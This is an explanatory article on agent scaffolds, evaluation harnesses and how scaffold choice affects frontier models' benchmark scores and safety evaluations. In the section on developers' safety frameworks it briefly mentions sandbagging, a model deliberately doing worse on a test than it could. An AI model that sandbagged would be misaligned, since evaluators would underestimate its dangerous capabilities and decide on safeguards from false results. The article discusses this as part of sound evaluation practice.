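# Open-source agent scaffolds and the reproducible evaluation of frontier language models

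## What an agent scaffold is and how it enters a benchmark score

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that lets the model carry out multi-step tasks. It builds the model's prompts, runs the commands the model returns, keeps the record of the work short enough for the model to read, and ends the attempt or starts another. Programmers use scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to have a model edit code on their own machines.

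Developers, buyers and governments compare the most capable ("frontier") models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Older benchmarks mostly consist of single questions with single answers, but many current ones consist of tasks such as fixing a bug in a large program, which can take dozens of actions. A model cannot take any action without a scaffold, so the score measures the model and the scaffold together. Another laboratory needs the same scaffold to repeat the test or to compare its own model on equal terms. It can be sure of having the same one only if the scaffold is open, meaning that its code, prompts and default settings are public.

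### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot run anything; as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it answers one prompt and stops. A model given a bug report about a program with thousands of files cannot open any of them. It can write a request, such as one to search the source code for a function name, but another program has to read the request, do the search and put the result into a new prompt.

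Codex is a convenient example because OpenAI publishes its code and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of its loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers the alternatives by comparing the source code of 13 open coding scaffolds.

The loop starts with the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. Codex assembles it from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a note on file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and command shell, and finally the task. Codex includes separate files of general instructions for particular models, so a tester who changes only the model's name may also change the prompt.

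The scaffold then calls the model and parses its output, which is either a request for a tool or a closing message. Many model services deliver tool requests in a structured form that a program can read directly. Some scaffolds instead extract them from ordinary text by pattern matching. AutoCodeRover, one of Rombaut's 13, makes a second model call to turn the prose from the first call into a well-formed request. If one parser accepts a slightly malformed request and another rejects it, the agent gains or loses a step on the same model output.

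Next, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The scaffolds in Rombaut's sample range from offering no tools to offering 37 kinds of action. The smallest working set is a single command shell, which the model can use to read, search, edit and execute. The result the model receives may not match what happened. For example, in the part of its code written for Anthropic's models, Agentless answers every edit with the same sentence reporting success, and applies the edits afterwards. More commonly, scaffolds shorten long output, which requires someone to choose which part to drop.

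Every result lengthens the record, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process per call. Codex adds each new item to the end of the prompt until the total length passes a threshold, then replaces the record with a shorter one. In an early version, the model wrote the shorter record as a plain-language summary. Codex now gets it from a special OpenAI service. Part of it is encrypted, so someone reading the trajectory (the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results) cannot see everything the model carried forward. Rombaut counts seven strategies for this compression across the 13 scaffolds.

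The last part of a scaffold is the rule for continuing, retrying or stopping. Codex stops when the model sends a message without a tool request. Other scaffolds wait for an explicit submission or stop at a limit on steps or cost. Aider runs the project's checks after each edit and sends any failure back to the model, up to a set number of rounds. Agentless retries the whole fix, by default generating 20 candidates independently and choosing one by majority vote, but this would still appear as one attempt in a results table.

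Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the loop into symbols. Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t, including any stored memory, and let c be the scaffold's rule for building a context. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the context alone:

aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold combines sₜ, aₜ and oₜ into the next state. The model has access only to c(sₜ), not to the full state sₜ, so it cannot use anything that c leaves out in its next step.

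### Evaluation harness, environment and grader

Three more parts come between a model and its published score, and people sometimes confuse each of them with the scaffold.

| Part | What it does | In a bug-fixing benchmark | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffold | Builds prompts, runs tool calls, manages context, retries or stops | Codex | harness, agent harness, execution harness |
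| Evaluation harness | Starts the tasks, provides the environment, runs the scaffold, records the scores | A program that launches Codex on 500 tasks in turn | harness, eval harness, evaluation framework |
| Environment | Holds the files and programs on which the agent acts | A container with the code as it stood before the fix | sandbox, execution environment |
| Grader | Decides whether the attempt succeeded | Tests that the model never sees | scorer, judge, test suite |

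Sources use the word "harness" in different ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". Others drop the qualifier. Bolin uses plain "harness" for the scaffold, as do Zhang and colleagues and a survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face uses the two terms for different parts of one agent. The scaffold is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format), and the harness is the loop that runs it. A rough test works in most cases. If the software would still run when a customer uses the agent for real work, outside any benchmark, it is the scaffold.

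The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, for example, reproduced OpenAI's reported figures for the model GPT-5.4 to check its own setup. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it ran the scaffold, Codex, through an evaluation harness named Harbor.

The grader is separate from any tests that the scaffold or the model runs during an attempt. Those tests provide feedback, but passing them does not add to the score. The agent's closing message does not count either. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome to be graded is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

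### One bug under two scaffolds

In an invented example, a small Python program for invoices has a bug. According to the bug report, it treats "jpy" and "JPY" as two different currencies. The evaluation harness starts a container holding the code and passes the report to the scaffold. The model searches for the faulty comparison, finds it, and edits the program to convert every currency code to lower case on entry. This fixes the reported bug but creates a new one, because a table of exchange rates in another file lists its currencies in capitals. The model then issues a command to run the project's tests. They print 900 lines, and line 870 reads "KeyError: 'jpy'".

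The two runs are identical up to this point, and both scaffolds return at most 200 lines of output to the model. Scaffold A keeps the first 200, which contain the names of test files and some harmless warnings, and adds a note that it has cut the rest. The model replies that the bug is fixed. Scaffold A ends the attempt when the model sends a message without a tool request, so the grader now runs its hidden tests. The exchange-rate lookup crashes, and the task counts as failed.

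Scaffold B keeps the first 50 lines and the last 150, so the error line reaches the model. The model looks up the table of rates, changes the conversion from lower-case to upper-case, runs the tests again and stops. The hidden tests pass.

So the same model fails or succeeds depending only on which 200 lines it gets back. If 25 tasks in a benchmark of 500 depended on this choice, the pass rate (the share of tasks solved with one attempt each) would change by five percentage points.

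A different model might have read the note about the cut, run the tests again with a filter for errors, and solved the task under scaffold A as well. This is a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' claim that the response to an error is a property of the scaffold and does not improve when the model does. The scaffold determines whether the model is shown the error, but some models are better than others at looking for it and knowing what to do with it. The same model under the same scaffold can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance, so one pair of trajectories like this would not prove anything about two actual scaffolds.

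### The score as B(M, H)

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M under scaffold H. A table row that reads "Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9%" gives M and the score but omits H. The model scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, so a row with either number would be correct.

Comparing two rows is worse. Suppose a table lists one model at B(M₁, H₁) and another at B(M₂, H₂) and does not name the scaffolds. The gap between them splits into two parts:

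B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

The first bracket compares the two models under one scaffold, which is the comparison most readers of the table want. The second compares the two scaffolds on one model. The table gives only the sum, so a five-point lead could come from a better model, a better scaffold around an equal model, or a much better scaffold around a worse model. To separate the brackets, someone has to run M₂ under H₁.

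One could equally run M₁ under H₂ and compare the models under that scaffold. The two comparisons may differ because a scaffold can suit one model better than another, as the truncation rule above did. This difference is the model-scaffold interaction, and if it is large enough, it reverses the models' ranking.

Zhang and colleagues include prompts, tools, step limits and code isolation in H. The score also depends on things that most people would put in neither M nor H. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that the same open model can score differently depending on which company serves it. The setup is the full combination of scaffold, settings, budget, model access and environment, and B(M, H) is a well-defined number only once the rest of the setup is fixed.

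Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold affects a benchmark score relative to the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more among comparable frontier models on long tasks, while Rombaut considers model capability the larger influence. The case for reporting both the scaffold and the model holds under either view.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

SWE-bench Verified has been the usual benchmark for scaffolds. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs some tests that failed before the fix and some that passed, and the model succeeds only if all of them now pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on only the 484 tasks that work on its machines, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

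OpenAI, which created the Verified set in 2024, announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks were faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models could not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the full set). In one, the tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. The second reason is contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means that those tasks were in its training data. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

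SWE-bench Verified Mini is a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified that is cheaper to run and graded the same way. Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

SWE-bench Pro, developed by the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of grading on longer tasks, and its public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI recommended it in February as the replacement. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, a panel of engineers flagged 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, as before, while others were so loose that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in the same post, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks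 to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026.

Much of the evidence about scaffolds comes from these two benchmarks, and their flaws probably affect it less than they affect the model rankings. If a test rejects every correct fix, the same model fails the task with either scaffold, so the task doesn't change the difference between the two scores. Contamination is a bigger concern, because a model that has memorized which file the original fix changed benefits less from a scaffold that helps it search. Contaminated tasks may therefore make some scaffold choices look less important than they are.

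Terminal-Bench sets technical tasks on a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a small machine-learning model, and checks the result with tests. Anthropic mentions ambiguous tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the tests looked in one particular place. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues still listed Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks with significant headroom. The highest score that Zhang and colleagues cite for its second version is 77.0%, from GPT-5.4 in spring 2026, and newer models may well have passed it.

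TAU-bench (also written τ-bench) tests customer service in settings such as a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. This model is part of the environment and also needs to be held fixed, since Epoch AI notes that the choice of model can shift the score considerably. The grader compares the company's database at the end with the state that correct handling would have produced. Results often include pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed; an agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of about 42%. On the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, but the grader marked it as a failure.

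ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players. Since the agent learns the rules only from its own earlier moves, how a scaffold stores and compresses those moves can directly affect the score.

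## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, and the two scores are useful to different readers. A company choosing a model for its own scaffold wants to know which model is better under equal conditions. A government office worried about misuse wants to know how much the model can do at its best. A company about to buy Claude Code licences wants to know how well Claude Code works, and may not care which model is inside.

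### Three questions and their scaffold policies

In terms of B(M, H), these readers want different quantities, and each quantity requires a different way of handling the scaffold.

| Question | Quantity | What to do about the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | B(M₁, H) − B(M₂, H) | Run every model under the same scaffold, and tune it to none of them |
| How much can the model do at its best? | The maximum of B(M, H) over all usable scaffolds H | Try several scaffolds and adapt them to the model |
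| How well does the product work? | B(M, Hₚ), where Hₚ is the product's own scaffold | Run the product as customers get it |

A fixed-scaffold comparison runs every model under the same scaffold and settings, so its ranking holds for that scaffold but may not hold for another. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds, a different model came first each time. However, the winning margins were 2.5 points or less on 100 tasks, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

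A best-available-setup result is the score under the strongest setup the evaluator could find or build. Nobody can try every scaffold, so the true maximum stays unknown, and the result depends partly on how hard the evaluator looked. If one team spends a month on prompts and tools for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, nobody can tell from the two results which model is better.

A product test keeps the vendor's decisions about cost, speed and permissions, even when they lower the score. Suppose a coding agent stops after 50 steps because longer sessions would lose the vendor money. A product test should keep that limit because customers will face it too, but a test of the model's best performance should remove it.

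A run of Claude Opus 4.5 under Claude Code tests the product and is one candidate for the model's best result, but using it to compare models leads to mistakes. On the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues cite, six leading models score between 41.0% and 45.9% under SEAL, with Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. A reader who compares its Claude Code score of 55.4% with the lowest model's 41.0% will conclude that it leads by 14.4 points, but under the same scaffold it leads by 4.9. The other 9.5 points come from the change of scaffold, and the lowest model might gain as much from a scaffold that suits it. A company that pays more for Claude Opus 4.5 and runs it in an in-house scaffold has no reason to expect the larger gap.

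People make a similar mistake when they treat the rise in a benchmark's top score as a measure of how much models have improved. The rapid rise in the best SWE-bench Pro score is a fair record of what the best systems could do at each date. But scaffolds changed along with models, so the rise would show how much the models improved only if someone had also run the older models under the newer scaffolds.

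### How much to hold fixed

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) take the strictest position in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. They want evaluators to compare models using the same setup for every model and benchmark, changing only the tasks and tools from one benchmark to the next. The fixed setup includes the interface for calling the model, the format of the record it reads, the rule for shortening that record, the parser for tool requests, and the environment.

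A prompt can belong partly to the task and partly to the scaffold. A customer-service benchmark has to tell the model that it works for an airline, and Zhu and colleagues count such instructions as part of the task. They count advice about how to plan or recover from errors as part of the scaffold. The amount of advice varies a lot. The prompt for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool requests, has about 200 words and specifies only an output format. The prompt in smolagents, an open scaffold from Hugging Face, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. A model tested with the smolagents prompt therefore gets help that a model tested with the Berkeley prompt lacks.

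Zhu and colleagues' main argument for a standard scaffold is the usual one for a controlled experiment. Engineers compare two wing shapes in a wind tunnel at the same air speed, density and temperature so that they can attribute any difference to the wing, even though no aircraft flies in such steady conditions. The standard would not apply to products such as Claude Code and Codex, so companies could go on changing their scaffolds. The standard would also change through numbered versions, and scores would not be compared across versions. This answers most of the worry that a standard scaffold would slow down scaffold design. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many models on several benchmarks, has already used a shared scaffold built on smolagents, so the idea is practical.

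Zhu and colleagues object to using a vendor's agent as the shared scaffold because a vendor designs its agent around its own model, and often trains the model to suit the agent. A competitor's score in that agent therefore measures how well its model works with another company's design. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from LangChain, a company that makes agent software, where a scaffold tuned around one model gave a lower score with another.

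The same objection applies, in a weaker form, to smolagents or any other shared scaffold. As Zhang and colleagues note, every standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with the properties of models, so a scaffold can favour one model over another. The interface can do the same. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on TAU-bench between its own interface and the ChatCompletions format, which OpenAI introduced and nearly every model service accepts. Sending all requests through ChatCompletions may therefore put MiniMax's model far below its usual performance, even though every model is treated identically. It seems better to let each model use the interface its developer recommends, hold the rest of the setup constant, and report the difference in interfaces.

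Zhu and colleagues also allow researchers to write their own scaffolds, and say the scores stay comparable if the scaffolds share an inference interface, a route for tool calls and a format for memory. These conditions don't cover the prompt, so two scaffolds could meet all three even if their prompts differed by 1,800 words of advice. The exception is therefore too broad by their own reasoning.

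Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its writers' views rather than the organisation's, makes a more modest recommendation. A standard scaffold such as the small, open-source mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capability. The writers warn against customising the scaffold for each model in a comparison, since the evaluator may end up tuning it to the benchmark. They also accept that either choice has drawbacks for reproducibility and engineering work.

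A leading product is a sensible place to start looking for a model's best performance, because its vendor has already done much of the tuning. But the vendor built it for customers with ordinary work and limited budgets, so an evaluator who has one narrow kind of task and can spend more on each attempt may be able to do better.

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. The evaluator can use one fixed scaffold for all of them, or can deliberately vary the scaffold and run every model under every scaffold. Even the smallest version of the second design, with two models and two scaffolds, takes four sets of runs instead of two, but it shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues require evaluators to disclose the scaffold in both designs. They doubt that the field will ever settle on a single scaffold, partly because vendors compete on their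 scaffolds.

They acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from trying ten scaffolds and publishing the comparison most favorable to its model. Having the evaluator name the scaffold before testing protects better against this. One locked scaffold is probably enough when two models' scores are far apart, but a lead of two or three points under a single scaffold is weak evidence about the models, so testing with more scaffolds is worth the money.

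### Whether model and scaffold can be separated

Some people argue that evaluators should test complete agents instead of trying to score the model alone. Nobody uses a model without a scaffold, they say, so such a score describes something that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment correctly, but reply that deploying an agent and comparing models are different jobs. A company that deploys an agent should take any improvement it can get, whether from the model or the scaffold. But a reader who treats a table as a ranking of models wants to know what the model contributed, and the table can't show that if the scaffold changed from row to row.

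The reply is strongest where people choose the model and the scaffold separately. A company with its own scaffold H can replace the model in an afternoon, and B(M₁, H) − B(M₂, H) is exactly what it gains or loses. The objection keeps some force where a vendor trains a model for one scaffold and nearly all customers use the two together. A product test would be more useful to these customers than a test under a neutral scaffold, which few of them will use.

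Zhu and colleagues answer a related complaint, that controlled environments are unlike real work, by comparing an evaluation to a written exam. An exam can't cover everything, they say, but a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. That inference may be reasonable for environments, but it is a bad one for scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 solves about one more task in every ten under Claude Code than under SEAL, so some of its failures under SEAL would have been successes in practice.

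### Why a safety evaluation needs the model's best performance

This inference from failure does the most damage in safety evaluations. Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the model succeeds without cheating, it has the capability. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that it failed under that setup. In symbols, for any scaffold H that the evaluator tries,

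B(M, H) ≤ the maximum of B(M, H′) over all usable scaffolds H′

so, apart from chance and cheating, a measured score can be too low as a statement of what the model can do, but not too high.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of computer-attack tasks. If the scaffold matters as much on those tasks as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the same model could score 45.9% with one scaffold and be released without the safeguards, or score 55.4% with another and be released with them. An attacker could use the better scaffold, or build an even better one months after the release.

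If a fixed scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. But a safety evaluation compares a model's score with an absolute threshold, so the same ten points can change the decision. This is why safety evaluators put so much work into elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. If an evaluator repeatedly adjusts the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score, the prompts may come to fit those tasks, and the score will overstate how well the model does on others. A developer could then restrict a model unnecessarily, though for a safety decision this error is usually less harmful than underestimating the model.

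### What developers' safety frameworks commit them to

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need additional safeguards. The second version dates from 15 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capabilities. OpenAI has thus adopted the inequality above as company policy. This also implies that a result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may find a better scaffold.

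OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines tests that need few resources and can be run often with rarer, more thorough "Deep Dives". It also lists research categories, areas where it commits the company to developing its elicitation techniques further. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A better scaffold might not fix a low score caused by sandbagging.

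OpenAI applied the framework to its model Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, says that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. This wording matters for elicitation because a low score under a weak scaffold is not enough to rule a capability out. The same score would let the model through if the developer only had to act on proof that the capability was present.

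Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter ones. Otherwise, the company needed the stricter safeguards and a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that they were enough. Both conditions depend on elicitation, because a poor scaffold makes a model look further from the threshold than it is and can make the follow-up assessment look reassuring too.

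Anthropic substantially revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes Risk Reports, with provisions for publication and external review. An earlier revision, which Anthropic dates to 29 April, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. For elicitation, the value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the final scores can't tell whether a low one reflects the model or the scaffold, but might be able to if also given the list of scaffolds and some trajectories.

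### What official guidance asks of evaluators

The European Union's guidance is in the Safety and Security Chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a fault in the procedure. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions.

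These requirements can call for different scaffolds. Another laboratory can easily rerun a test that uses a fixed, open scaffold. But if real users have a much stronger one, a low score on that test is weak evidence of how the model performs in real conditions. An evaluator can meet both requirements by building the strongest setup available and publishing enough of it for others to repeat the test.

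In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invites comments until 31 March. The draft covers agents as well as plain language models. It uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation, as the International Network notes. In separate advice on cheating, NIST recommends that each benchmark have standard expectations about what agents may use, so that results from different evaluators are comparable.

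The International Network, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, issued its own advice, based on the NIST draft, in July 2026. The Network formally excludes agent tests from the advice and refers readers to NIST and others for scaffold design, but notes that its practices also apply to many agent tests. Most usefully here, the Network distinguishes grading answers from producing them. It advises evaluators to grade every model the same way, whatever their purpose. How far they should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, since testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it shows little about what it could do with a suitable one.

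In the Network's view, elicitation should bring out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the question, which isn't necessarily the maximum. That is the level ordinary users would reach if the test is of typical performance, or the level a determined attacker could reach if it is of misuse. The Network therefore wants evaluators to state their purpose before they design or run an evaluation, and to refer to it in the published report.

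It also instructs evaluators to record each change they make to the setup during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect on the score, and to list the settings they discarded. They should report the reasoning effort (how much text the model may generate for itself before answering), the company that served the model, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Safeguards matter in a misuse test because a refusal can look like an inability.

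To prevent tuning to the test, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into three groups: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until tuning is over and then uses for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The final group would contain about 146 to 219 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but only 10 to 15 of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini, where each task would then be worth 7 to 10 percentage points. An evaluator with a benchmark that small would do better to tune the scaffold on other tasks of the same kind and keep all 50 for the final run.

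## Choosing an open scaffold

Six open scaffolds cover most of the designs in use: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, Agentless, OpenHands, Terminus 2 and the ReAct agent in Inspect. They differ mainly in how much their programmers decided in advance rather than leaving to the model.

### How the six scaffolds work

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced SWE-agent in 2024, when models handled an ordinary command shell badly. Printing a 3,000-line file, for example, filled the context with code unrelated to the bug. The original version therefore has its own commands. One opens a file in a window of about 100 lines that the model can scroll, and others return short lists of search results. The edit command rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. Components called history processors shorten older outputs before each model call. An attempt ends when the model issues a submit command or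 reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can raise the score of an unchanged model.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard uses SWE-agent for most of its rows, with a limit of 250 turns and no cap on cost. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.89% on it, so SWE-agent is evidently the scaffold behind the 45.9% that Zhang and colleagues list under the name SEAL. The top five rows use mini-SWE-agent instead, which the leaderboard marks only with an asterisk. Gemini 3.1 Pro in fifth place (46.10%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in sixth therefore ran under different scaffolds.

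The same researchers wrote mini-SWE-agent a year later to see whether a far simpler program would work nearly as well. Its only tool is the shell. Each command runs in a fresh process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The scaffold adds every step to the end of the record and never summarises it. To finish, the model prints a fixed phrase followed by its patch, according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation framework that copies this configuration. The SWE-agent team says the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole program at about 9,000 lines, which is closer to what a thorough auditor would have to read.

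SWE-bench's maintainers run every model under mini-SWE-agent for their "Bash Only" results, which they now show by default for the Verified set. They fix faults in the scaffold and clarify its prompt but do not tune it for higher scores. Vals AI, a company that publishes model comparisons, also used a minimal shell-only scaffold for every model on this benchmark, but has since archived the benchmark.

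Agentless has no agent loop. It calls the model in a fixed sequence of stages to find the files and lines that probably need changing, write candidate fixes, and help test and choose among them. The model can't decide to go back and search again. Each stage gets a new prompt containing what the earlier stages selected, so the record does not keep growing, and the attempt ends after the last stage. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-agent solved 23.2%, which suggests that a fixed sequence helped a model that was poor at choosing its own steps. However, the newest model with an Agentless score in the June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues is DeepSeek V3, from 2024. Agentless can also only attempt tasks that end in a patch to existing code.

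OpenHands gives the model a much larger set of tools: a shell, a file editor, a web browser and an interactive Python session. When the record gets long, a component called a condenser can replace older events with a summary. The model ends the attempt by calling a finish tool, unless it reaches the step limit first. Developers also use OpenHands for ordinary programming, as they do Goose and OpenCode, two other open agents that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes as widely deployed.

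Terminus 2 is part of Harbor, an evaluation harness from Terminal-Bench's developers. The model replies in JSON with an analysis and a batch of commands. Terminus 2 types these commands into a live terminal session and returns what appears on the screen. Changes of folder therefore persist, and the model can operate a program that waits for input, such as a debugger. If the context fills up, the scaffold has the model summarise the work so far. The model ends the attempt by marking the task complete and then confirming it. CAIS uses Terminus 2 for all the SWE-bench Pro scores on its public dashboard.

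Harbor is separate from Terminus 2 and can run other scaffolds in the same containers, including Codex. CAIS found several faults in Harbor during its first large runs and contributed the fixes. Hugging Face's *harbor-hf*, a companion tool, archives the logs, the grader's output and checksums before it publishes any result. But the complete sessions stay in private storage, so outside readers have to trust whoever holds them.

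Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is also an evaluation harness that includes a scaffold. The scaffold is named after ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The evaluator supplies the tools, which may be a shell alone or a shell with an editor and a browser, so two laboratories could both report "Inspect's ReAct agent" but use quite different setups. If the model replies without requesting a tool, the scaffold sends a message telling it to continue. The attempt ends when the model calls a submit tool. By default, it also ends if the message history outgrows the context window, although the evaluator can have older messages removed instead.

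| Scaffold | Tools | Context handling | Normal end of an attempt | Licence | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Special viewing, search and editing commands, plus a shell | Shortens older outputs | Submit command | MIT | Scale Labs, most rows |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell | Keeps the whole record | Fixed phrase | MIT | SWE-bench's Bash Only; Scale Labs, top five rows |
| Agentless | None that the model can choose | New prompt for each stage | End of the pipeline | MIT | Only older models in Guo and colleagues' survey |
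| OpenHands | Shell, editor, browser, Python | Summarises older events | Finish tool | MIT, with separate terms for its enterprise code | SWE-bench Verified, up to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Terminus 2 | Live terminal | Summarises when nearly full | Confirmed completion | Apache 2.0 | CAIS; Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard |
| Inspect's ReAct agent | Chosen by the evaluator | Stops or removes messages, as set | Submit tool | MIT | Evaluators who use Inspect, including the Institute |

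The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both let anyone copy, change and republish the code, which is enough for another laboratory to repeat a run. Projects sometimes change their licences, so the licence file in the exact version used is the one to check.

A scaffold's default settings matter as well as its design, and an evaluator who uses the scaffold unchanged from its repository adopts those settings too. Rombaut declined to run benchmarks for his comparison of scaffolds because step limits, cost caps and default models would have made it hard to isolate the effect of the architecture.

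### Minimal or feature-rich

A minimal scaffold is easier to describe, audit and repeat, and it contains fewer choices that might happen to suit one developer's models. The usual argument for a richer one is that it scores higher. With older models it did. The SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected include three Claude models under both mini-SWE-agent and a version of SWE-agent with shell and editing tools:

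| Model | SWE-agent with tools | mini-SWE-agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | 52.8% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4% | 64.9% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% | 67.6% | 5.6 |

The difference falls by nearly half as the models improve, probably because stronger models need less help. The SWE-agent team gives the same reason for dropping most of its special tools. The benchmark may also have contributed, since its faulty tasks limit how high any score can go and so bring the top scores closer together.

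With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of the tasks and OpenHands 77.6%, a difference of four tasks in 500. Guo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a scaffold does not predict its effectiveness, but they acknowledge that the runs were not matched. The mini-SWE-agent run used extended thinking. At medium reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% under the same scaffold, a drop three times as large as the gap between the two scaffolds. Even so, GPT-5.5 has reached 82.6% under mini-SWE-agent, so a shell is enough for high scores on fixing bugs in Python projects.

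On terminal tasks, by contrast, the choice of scaffold matters, though complexity is still a poor guide to performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% under Terminus 2 and 76.4% under Meta-Harness, a scaffold produced by automated search. It scored only 58.0% under Claude Code, which has many more features than Terminus 2.

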